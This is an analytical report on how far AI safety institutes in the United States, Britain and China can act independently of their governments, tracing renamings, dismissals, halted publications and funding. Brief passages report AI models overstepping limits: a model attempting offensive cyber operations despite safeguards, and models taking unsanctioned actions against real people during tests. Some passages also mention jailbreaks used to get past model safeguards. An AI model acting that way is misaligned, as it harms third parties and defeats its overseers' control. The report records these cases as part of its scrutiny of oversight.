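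Rost designed the framework and made all the ratings himself, and he presents the results as hypotheses for other raters to check. They are more useful as an organised list of weaknesses than as a measurement. The list also has a gap on independence from the state, because none of the six questions covers whether a minister can dismiss the institute's head or stop a report. Rost considers political interference under legitimacy and resilience, but his evidence on domination is mainly about developers withdrawing their cooperation. If ministers gained a formal veto over the institute's publications, some of his ratings might fall, but the framework has no separate place to record the veto.

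## The United States government's institute

Between June 2025 and October 2026, the Trump administration renamed the American institute twice, replaced its head and stopped most of its reports, without needing approval from Congress. It announced the new names and appointments publicly, but most of what outsiders know about its reasons comes from anonymous officials.

### Three names in three years

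The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for industry. According to MeriTalk, the institute was originally meant to lead federal work on AI safety and trust, including tests of advanced models. Developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models.

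In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute became industry's main government contact for testing, and its new tasks put more weight on national security and competition with other countries. Much of the old work continued. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie described the change as a new name for the same core mission. The department did not immediately answer when CIO Dive asked how the old and new bodies differed.

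The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then gave the institute the more specific job of studying Chinese models and, "as appropriate", publishing evaluations of whether they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. By May 2026 the institute had published two assessments of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Some officials wanted the institute to have a narrower role. At a House hearing in January 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said it should focus on standards because that was what NIST was really good at. That would have changed the institute more than its renaming did, because a body that only writes standards makes no findings about particular models. Kratsios seems to have changed his position since then, as he told another hearing in July that testing models required more resources.

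The institute got its third name after President Trump decided in September 2026 to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". By 30 September, NIST had retitled its old web page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). By 12 October, news reports were calling the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This second renaming changed little besides the wording, since the task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* keeps the main objectives of 2025. The institute still makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, looks for hidden backdoors in foreign systems and opposes "burdensome" foreign regulation.

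### A director removed within days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute, but he was out after four days. According to Mitchell, who writes for the conservative Daily Signal, the department picked somebody else while Burns was still being onboarded, and an official thanked him and said it had decided to move in a different direction. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House demanded his resignation after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

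The department's statement confirms the change of director but does not mention Anthropic, so the reported motive rests on unnamed sources. The timing makes it plausible, since in February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance (Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*). The government's hostility was inconsistent, though. Mitchell cites a report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time.

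The White House could have had the more respectable worry that a director shouldn't judge a company he has just left. But a general rule against former employees of AI developers would also have excluded Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee who was still the institute's head of AI safety in July. A rule covering only recent jobs might not have excluded him, but no official has publicly described one.

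Chris Fall replaced Burns. Fall had trained as a neuroscientist and run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. The department praised his "scientific leadership".

### Testing agreements and the June order

On 5 May the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the two sides had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives. The tests would take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

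Later that month the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website that described the agreements without explanation, Transformer reported. Two people familiar with the institute told Transformer in July that testing was continuing as before, but the deletion made it harder for outsiders to check what the companies had promised.

On 2 June Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security, which appears in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. It set up a voluntary process for examining powerful models:

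1. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, develop classified tests of what models can do in a cyberattack.
2. They decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, who can use it to strengthen their defences.
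4. The head of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes. Developers had some success in shaping it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares the signed text with a May draft that allowed the government up to 90 days, although some in the industry had wanted 14.

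BGR also found that the signed version added the Commerce Secretary, who heads the institute's parent department, to the officials whom the others must consult. But the three officials in charge of the tests all work outside that department. The order reduced the institute's mandate without rewriting its task list, which still includes "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks. This division of work is defensible because the NSA knows more about cyberattacks and is used to handling secrets. The main disadvantage for the public is that an intelligence agency now controls the results.

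### Which reports stopped

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told the institute to stop publishing its findings from tests of advanced models. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a second-hand summary, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of these officials. It says the halt was to last until the administration had put the executive order into effect. None of the accounts reproduces a written instruction.

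The halt was only partial. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report, and the institute then published an assessment of it. In July the American and British institutes jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The Associated Press's statement in November that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

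Both of these exceptions concern Chinese models, and the institute appears to have stopped assessing even those for propaganda and censorship. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited press reports that its latest assessments no longer covered the subject. The AI Action Plan had told the institute to study it, so a wish to protect the administration's policy does not easily explain the omission.

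The public could therefore still read about weaknesses in Chinese models while the government withheld results on American ones. Confidentiality may explain part of the difference, since American developers share unreleased models with the institute privately, whereas anyone can download Kimi K3. But the arrangement also suits a government that wants customers to buy American. Readers can't tell how much each reason matters, so they have grounds to discount even accurate reports about Chinese models.

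The first objection from Congress came from Ted Budd (2026), a senator from the president's own Republican Party. He wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June to ask that the institute be free to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing results helps outside researchers improve their own tests, and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He did not object to the NSA's new role, and wanted the two bodies to work together.

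### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, a few days after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used its export-control powers, which normally restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The timeline comes from a letter by five Democrats (U.S. Senate, 2026).

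The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted all the restrictions on 30 June. It had cited an undisclosed national security concern, which the senators say was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. Lutnick said Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

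The two sides disagree about how this happened. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official says the administration never wanted to take the models offline but its "hands were tied". A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the problem. The official also says the decision had nothing to do with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, although Axios saw the same personality clashes in both.

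The institute seems to have tested the model days before the order, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. But the seven officials Politico named as participants in the first discussions came from the White House, the Treasury and the upper ranks of the Commerce Department. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, and Financial Express credits him with talks on restoring access. The pressure to reopen access came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Wiles does not usually handle AI policy, but Bessent had persuaded her that Mythos might threaten the financial sector (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026)).

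The order formally came from the department that houses the institute, so the testers' place in that department had not given them much influence. This doesn't mean the administration ignored their advice. The institute's results are not public, and they may have supported the restrictions, opposed them or had little bearing on the jailbreak. If the institute had published even a short summary, outsiders could have judged whether the decision followed the evidence.

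OpenAI also limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration, and Transformer found that the institute again had only a marginal role. Transformer compared the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and those that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Both companies' documents list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American one found. The American testers may have found problems that the companies did not credit to them, but the documents suggest that the British work was more useful to the developers.

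### Fall's resignation and the questions from Congress

Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed his departure and that an official said his appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement called him the "next Director" and, at least as Mitchell quotes it, did not mention a short term. Khanna's letter cites public reporting that the White House "ousted" him, but elsewhere says he resigned. None of the July accounts shows that anyone forced him out.

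Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the institute's acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant on 8 November, 16 weeks later. The vacancy gives the administration some control over the institute, whether or not anyone intends it, because Raman has a much larger agency to run and an acting head is in a weak position to defend the institute in an argument with the White House.

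The institute was also missing from Gold Eagle, a White House programme that started in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The Commerce Department took part, according to NDTV.

In August members of Congress asked for explanations. The five senators wrote to six senior officials, none of them at the institute, and asked them to explain the roles of several bodies, including the institute. They also asked what legal authority the administration had for restricting models, how a company could appeal, and whether independent experts could take part in the testing. Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify the removal of Burns and Fall, the deleted agreements and the blocked reports. In the autumn the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about the institute and received a general statement about American leadership.

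### Reporting to the White House

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the other leaders as the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force reports directly to Trump and Wiles, and its stated task is to coordinate government work to keep America's lead in AI. Developers had signed the White House accord days earlier, and the administration has not said how it will monitor their compliance.

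Nobody from the institute is among the force's leaders. Trump turned to his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for advice on the risks of AI. Its members include David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI adviser.

In October, eight days after the announcement, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute six months earlier. That would date the invitation to April, the month in which Burns was appointed and removed. Reuters, in a summary of the report carried by CNA, said it could not immediately reach the White House or the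 department.

The Associated Press account of 8 November is milder, since its two sources described only a request to report informally. The two stories make it likely that supervision changed in some way, but they do not establish whether anyone physically moved or who now approves the institute's work. Informal reporting also makes responsibility hard to trace. If a report never appears, Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross or somebody working for Clayton might have stopped it.

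This may change in 2027, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI policy. From January, the new majority can subpoena the answers that Khanna and the senators could only request.

### Whether any step answered a finding

Governments can control a monitor by punishing it for a particular result or by making unwelcome results less likely beforehand. The steps taken in 2026 can be sorted by method of control, quality of evidence and stated reason.

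| Step | Means of control | Evidence | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns's removal, April | Appointment and removal | Commerce confirmed the change; unnamed sources for the White House's part | A "different direction"; unofficially, his work for Anthropic |
| Agreements deleted from the website, May | Publication | Transformer's report | None |
| Executive order, June | Mandate and access | Official text | Security and innovation |
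| Public reports stopped, June | Publication | Press reports; no published instruction | New classified process, according to a second-hand account |
| Fall's departure, July | Appointment and removal | Commerce confirmed it | The post was temporary |
| Staff reporting to the White House, autumn | Closest to appointment, since it changes who supervises them | Unnamed current and former officials | Poor coordination |

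None of these steps followed a known finding that embarrassed the administration. Burns had no time to make one. The last assessment Budd mentions from before the halt on publication covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and suited the administration's policy. By contrast, the dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics came within hours of a bad jobs report.

A finding that nobody outside government has seen might still have provoked one of the steps. The most likely candidate is the June test of Anthropic's model, but the Journal had reported the halt on publication three days before the export restrictions, and there's no sign that the test results prompted Fall's departure in July. The present evidence fits a struggle between offices better than retaliation, because nearly every step moved authority away from the Commerce Department and towards the White House or the security agencies,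 and Cairncross appears in several of them.

This is only slightly reassuring. Controlling the institute in advance leaves less evidence than dismissing someone after a bad report, because the government never has to say which conclusion it disliked. Advance control also affects every later test, including those where the institute and the White House would have agreed.

### Money and staff

The Associated Press says the British institute has about eight times the American institute's budget, while Transformer says it has almost six times as much. Both are roughly right, because they use different totals for the American budget. Congress gave the American institute $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's total is $15 million because it adds half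 of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the institute can spend over two years.

The British institute's £66 million is about $88 million if a pound is worth $1.33. The ratios then work out as follows:

| American total | Amount | British budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Money from Congress | $10 million | 8.8 |
| With this year's half of the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| Level in the House bill | $20 million | 4.4 |
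| Level that the bill's sponsor thinks necessary | $100 million | 0.9 |

The lower total is the better guide to what the institute can count on, because the loan lasts only two years and is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. It doesn't say which staff it counted, but if it meant the 100 or so technical staff the British institute advertises, the American one has roughly 30. Losing three senior people to the White House would matter a good deal in a body of that size.

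There is little evidence that the administration used money to punish the institute. Congress sets the appropriation, the amount stayed the same after the change of president, and Kratsios publicly supported an increase. He told the July hearing that the government struggles to recruit testers because companies pay them far more, and he suggested short "tours of duty" for outside experts. OpenAI also asked for more money and support for the institute. The House science committee unanimously approved the bill that would establish the institute in law and authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

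Even a flat budget weakens the institute as its work becomes harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking only an agent's final answer can miss a serious mistake made along the way. Testers have to examine every step, which takes more staff time than scoring a list of answers, and there is no standard method for doing it.

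### The case for closeness

Supporters of moving the institute towards the White House expect it to gain influence, money and better coordination. Their strongest argument is about influence. The people who decided what to do about Mythos worked in or near the White House, and the institute's technical knowledge was of little use to them if they received it late or through a department they distrusted. Testers who work alongside the decision makers can correct a mistake before it becomes an order. The move could also end the confusion over who speaks for the government, which matters to a company that may lose its customers within hours.

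The results so far are discouraging, with no example on record of closeness to the White House increasing the institute's influence. If Kratsios and Cairncross began helping to manage the institute in April, it was already close to the White House during the months when it had little say over Anthropic's models, stopped most public reporting and was left out of Gold Eagle. Supporters could reply that sharing control with Commerce was the problem and that a full move would fix it. They could also say that six months is too short to affect a budget that Congress sets once a year.

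Critics worry that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, raised a different objection, to the choice of Clayton and a Pentagon official to lead the new force. He argued that the choice turns model safety into a national security matter, which invites secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside. He also thinks decisions with such large public consequences need a public explanation.

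Both sides may be right, since a president can make good use of advice that the public never sees. The late 2026 arrangement gave the White House more control over the testers without guaranteeing that the public would see their results.

### Whether the institute is independent

The Associated Press's description of the institute as an "independent division" is legally wrong, or at least misleading. The institute sits two levels below the Commerce Secretary and, according to NIST's announcement of the May agreements, acts under Lutnick's direction. Its acting director also heads its parent agency. It has no board, no protected term for its director and no right to publish over an official's objection. Congress could give it some of these, but the Supreme Court's ruling on the president's power to dismiss officials limits how far Congress could protect the director.

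The phrase is more accurate if it means independence from developers, although the institute is officially industry's main contact in government and so has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

The institute may also once have had a good deal of independence in practice. Under Biden, its staff could probably publish unflattering results, such as those from its joint tests of Claude with its British counterpart, because no senior officials objected. When a later administration did object, it did not have to change any law to stop them.

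## Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute

The British institute has no more legal protection than the American one, but its government has treated it much better. Three prime ministers from two parties have kept it going, and it still publishes test results that embarrass American AI developers. It is less clear whether the institute could publish findings that embarrass British ministers.

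### Inside the civil service

The AI Security Institute moved from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce to run the government's overall strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Most of the institute's staff are civil servants. The Civil Service Code requires them to give ministers honest advice, but also to serve the government of the day, so they can't campaign against its policies.

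Sunak's government gave the AI Security Institute £100 million at the start, according to TIME. The institute now receives £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread over three years, that would raise its annual income by about 60%.

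Ordinary civil service salaries are too low to attract people who could work for an AI developer, so the AI Security Institute adds a technical allowance. Its job advertisements have offered the most senior researchers up to about £145,000, roughly half of it from the allowance. Leading developers pay far more. The institute can compete for staff only while the government keeps making an exception to its normal pay scales.

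Several of the institute's leaders have also worked for the Prime Minister or the intelligence services. Jade Leung advised the Prime Minister on AI while she was the institute's chief technology officer. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. De Zoete, who now directs the institute, once advised Sunak on AI. Transformer reports that the institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. These ties help the institute get secret information, but they also mean its leaders know well what ministers want to hear.

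### From safety to security

Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute in his Munich speech on 14 February 2025 and narrowed its focus to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the national security community, while other government programmes dealt with bias and discrimination.

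Bias and discrimination were the topics most clearly dropped from the AI Security Institute's remit. The institute kept some work on AI's wider effects on society, and in June 2026 it still listed research on how AI might influence people's views and reduce their autonomy.

The change suited a government that wanted good relations with the Trump administration, and no published finding seems to have prompted it. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Kyle presented the new name as a clearer description of work the institute was already doing, and the timing alone isn't enough to show that he had another motive.

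### Influence without powers

The institute's influence depends on developers finding its work useful, and developers have given it a lot of help. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, and internal guidance on its safety work. Anthropic let British and American government testers try to get around its jailbreak detection system.

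In return, the developers get testers with expert knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a private company may not have. CEPA, a think tank, reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the government told Parliament in March 2026 that developers had fixed many weaknesses found by the institute. Both companies' documents for their mid-2026 models also list weaknesses that the institute found.

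The institute gains some influence over others by publishing its findings. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the institute was the only body outside the United States that could test it, according to CEPA. Within a week, the institute published a warning about the model's ability to hack into critical infrastructure. By May 2026, it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and other governments were copying its approach (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)).

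Most of this evidence comes from people with a reason to praise the arrangement, such as developers who like to show that a government has checked their models and ministers who like to show that their institute works. A Google Public Policy Fellow wrote the CEPA piece, and the institute tests Google's models. Still, the developers' documents are fairly good evidence, since a company has little to gain from inventing weaknesses in its own product.

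Developers would often want to fix a weakness before release anyway. None of these accounts describes a developer cancelling a profitable release because the institute objected. The evidence that the institute influences repairs is therefore much stronger than any evidence that it influences whether a model is released.

### How it lost access and got it back

The AI Security Institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that this had never happened before with a major model, and that comparable American organisations did get access.

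A British official confirmed that the White House had asked for American authorities to review new models first (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). This request may explain the missing Mythos test, but Anthropic gave no reason. A month earlier, CEPA had quoted Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, describing its partnership with the American government as "very robust".

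The White House restored Britain's access to new AI models for safety tests in October after Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied it, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The tests that Narayan announced that month support the report.

In June, Britain asked for an exemption from the American order that cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one.

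The October reversal supports keeping the institute close to ministers, since a private evaluator would have had no cabinet minister to argue on its behalf. But the institute now owes its access partly to a government that wants good relations with Washington. If a future report threatened those relations, ministers could reasonably point out that publishing it might lose the institute access to the next model.

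### Whether it has contradicted its own government

The institute does not appear to have published any finding that directly contradicted British government policy. Its September report on GPT-6 Astra was awkward for OpenAI, and the November letter to Burnham supported his call for an international agreement. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) himself cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

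Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in April that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. The AI Security Institute's test results are in some tension with this government position, because repeatedly finding dangerous weaknesses before anyone has used a model would be an argument for regulating earlier. The institute has not made that argument itself, and the words "vast majority" allow ministers to treat the most advanced models differently.

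In August the AI Security Institute disclosed that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, and it changed its testing rules as a result (MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026)). This is decent evidence of candour, although the admission was easier to make because both companies had already disclosed similar failures.

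De Zoete's letter about Mythos 5.1 is perhaps the closest case, because it disclosed the lost access to a parliamentary committee while British officials were playing down the effect of the American request. But civil servants give evidence to such committees on behalf of ministers, so ministers may well have approved the letter.

This record doesn't prove that anyone silences the institute. The institute studies models and rarely judges policy, so it has few occasions to contradict ministers. The government has also become more worried about AI since the summer of 2026. But the institute doesn't publish all its findings, so outsiders can't rule out that it has held back awkward ones.

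A better test of the institute's independence would be an unfavourable finding about a product the government uses. Ministers have signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that cover public services. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that pilots using advanced AI have helped fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. If the institute found that a model in such a programme was unsafe, ministers would have to choose between publishing the result and protecting their own project.

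### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute looks much more independent on paper than the AI Security Institute. Five universities and a public research council founded it in 2015 as the national institute for data science, and it later added AI to its remit. It is a charity, so its trustees are legally responsible for running it and a minister can't dismiss its chief executive. But it relies heavily on public money, including a five-year, £100 million grant awarded in 2024.

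In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the Alan Turing Institute's chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. He wanted the institute to make defence and national security the core of its work, have executives with experience in those fields, and build closer links with the intelligence services. He said the institute should keep the funding it needed to make these changes, but that the government might review its longer-term funding the following year.

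The trustees could legally have refused, but they also had to keep the charity solvent, which would have been difficult without its main source of funding. Gurr agreed to put more emphasis on defence and national security, while continuing work on health and the environment where it matched the interests of the government and other funders. That summer the institute was also closing projects on subjects such as online safety, housing and health inequality.

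In August, staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, that the trustees were failing in their duties and that the threat to funding could make the institute collapse. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in early September, about two months after Kyle's letter, that she would step down. By then the institute had committed to the new direction.

Kyle had respectable reasons for intervening. An elected minister can fairly ask what public research money is for, and a review for the institute's public funder had already concluded that its governance and leadership needed to change. In late 2024 more than 90 staff had signed a letter expressing no confidence in the leadership. Innes might therefore have left without pressure from Kyle.

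The Turing Institute also does research rather than testing AI models for a government, and no particular finding seems to have provoked the letter, so the case is poor evidence of retaliation. It is better evidence that charitable status gives little protection to a body with one dominant funder. Earlier the same year, Kyle had changed the AI Security Institute's remit in a speech. He needed only slightly more effort with the Turing Institute, where he had to write a letter and mention money.

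### The argument over a statute

Labour came to power in 2024 having promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Radmore notes in *Government responds on governance of AI* that the government also promised to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing, before the institute took its current name. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told MPs and peers in October 2025 that the consultation on the promised bill had reportedly been delayed until 2026 and that the bill would probably be very narrow.

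The government's side prefers to regulate AI at the point of use and has argued that existing laws on data protection, equality and human rights apply whatever technology a company uses. In evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a witness added that the institute complements existing regulators by studying models before release. Diplomacy was probably a factor too, as The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

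The point-of-use argument works fairly well for something like a biased hiring tool, because the employer using it is subject to British law, but it works badly for a model that breaks into other organisations' computers during a test, before it has any customers.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, rejected the government's approach on 14 September 2026. After ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, the committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It objected that existing regulators can't test AI systems before release or stop a dangerous one, and that the AI Security Institute has no statutory power (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed*).

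A law that only gave the institute more power would not satisfy this committee, which is especially worried about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. Kyle had said the institute would not focus on discrimination. A separate regulator could deal with these problems and leave the institute to study security.

Other proposals would control developers more tightly. A public petition, Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, proposes giving the institute legal authority to test new models and block dangerous ones. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government support.

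Narayan replied in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Britain created an inspectorate in 1833, with only four inspectors, and used this to argue that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison also helps his critics, because Parliament gave those inspectors a legal right to enter mills, and the institute has no such right over AI developers.

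He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but his specific proposals were modest. The government would explore changes to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament and look at how to report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out that the proposals included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

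On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee added to the pressure with *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to require access to models, verify developers' safety claims independently or halt a release. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable, with research institutions informing the decision.

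Powers like these would make the institute less dependent on developers, but ministers could still choose its director and control its reports. To make it less dependent on ministers, Parliament would also have to protect the director and the publication of results. The committee's division of labour is compatible with both protections, since ministers can decide what to do about a finding without controlling whether the public sees it.

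A compulsory regime might also have drawbacks. Developers now voluntarily share internal guidance and models without safeguards. If a statute compelled them to share, they might involve lawyers and hand over only what it listed. A British law also could not settle a dispute like September's. If Britain required Anthropic, which is based in the United States, to provide a model that the White House had asked it to withhold, the company would have to defy one government or the other.

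The deadline for answering the human rights committee had passed by mid-November without any commitments from the government, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. When the business committee reported on 18 November, Britain still had no legislative framework for advanced AI, and the institute relied on voluntary access.

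## AI safety bodies in China

Chinese regulators can keep a generative AI service from the public until its developer has passed a safety assessment, a power that the Commons business committee wanted for Britain. The bodies best known for AI safety research in China don't have this power. Most belong to the state or are funded by it, and they test, advise and draft standards for the agencies that make the decisions.

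### Who founded, funds and supervises them

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the country's official counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as a network of eight existing institutions, listed in DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found no sign of separate staff, research teams or a budget. Its telephone number and address are at Tsinghua University. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA. It is unclear which ministry the association answers to, if any.

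To restrain CnAISDA, the government could put pressure on its eight members, all of which the state supervises. CnAISDA has no budget to cut and, at least at its launch, had no director to dismiss.

| Body | Origin | Money | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Eight institutions, 2025 | None of its own | Unclear |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | State telecoms research institute, 1957 | State funds and fees from industry | Industry ministry |
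| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai government, 2020 | Mainly public | Shanghai authorities |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Beijing government and science ministry, 2018 | Mainly public | The same two |
| Concordia AI | Brian Tse, 2020 | Private | No ministry |

The bodies in the first four rows have little legal independence. University members are similarly constrained, because their presidents are generally Communist Party officials. The planning agency also led the founding of the industry's own forum, the AI Industry Alliance, in 2017. CSET's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* describes how such alliances help bring Party officials and committees into the governance of private companies.

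Concordia AI is the main exception. It calls itself a social enterprise and says that no government funds it. It runs a platform that compares the risks of leading models. Its *AI Safety in China* describes the platform as an effort to evaluate those models independently. But Concordia AI works closely with state bodies, and in July 2025 it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory jointly published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models.

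### From training data to public release

The binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that uses a model only for research or internal work needs no clearance. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship, runs the process. Detailed requirements come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which published them in 2024. In outline, a developer goes through these steps:

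1. It checks its training data. Staff read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. It tests the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions, drawn from a bank that covers 31 listed risks. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer.
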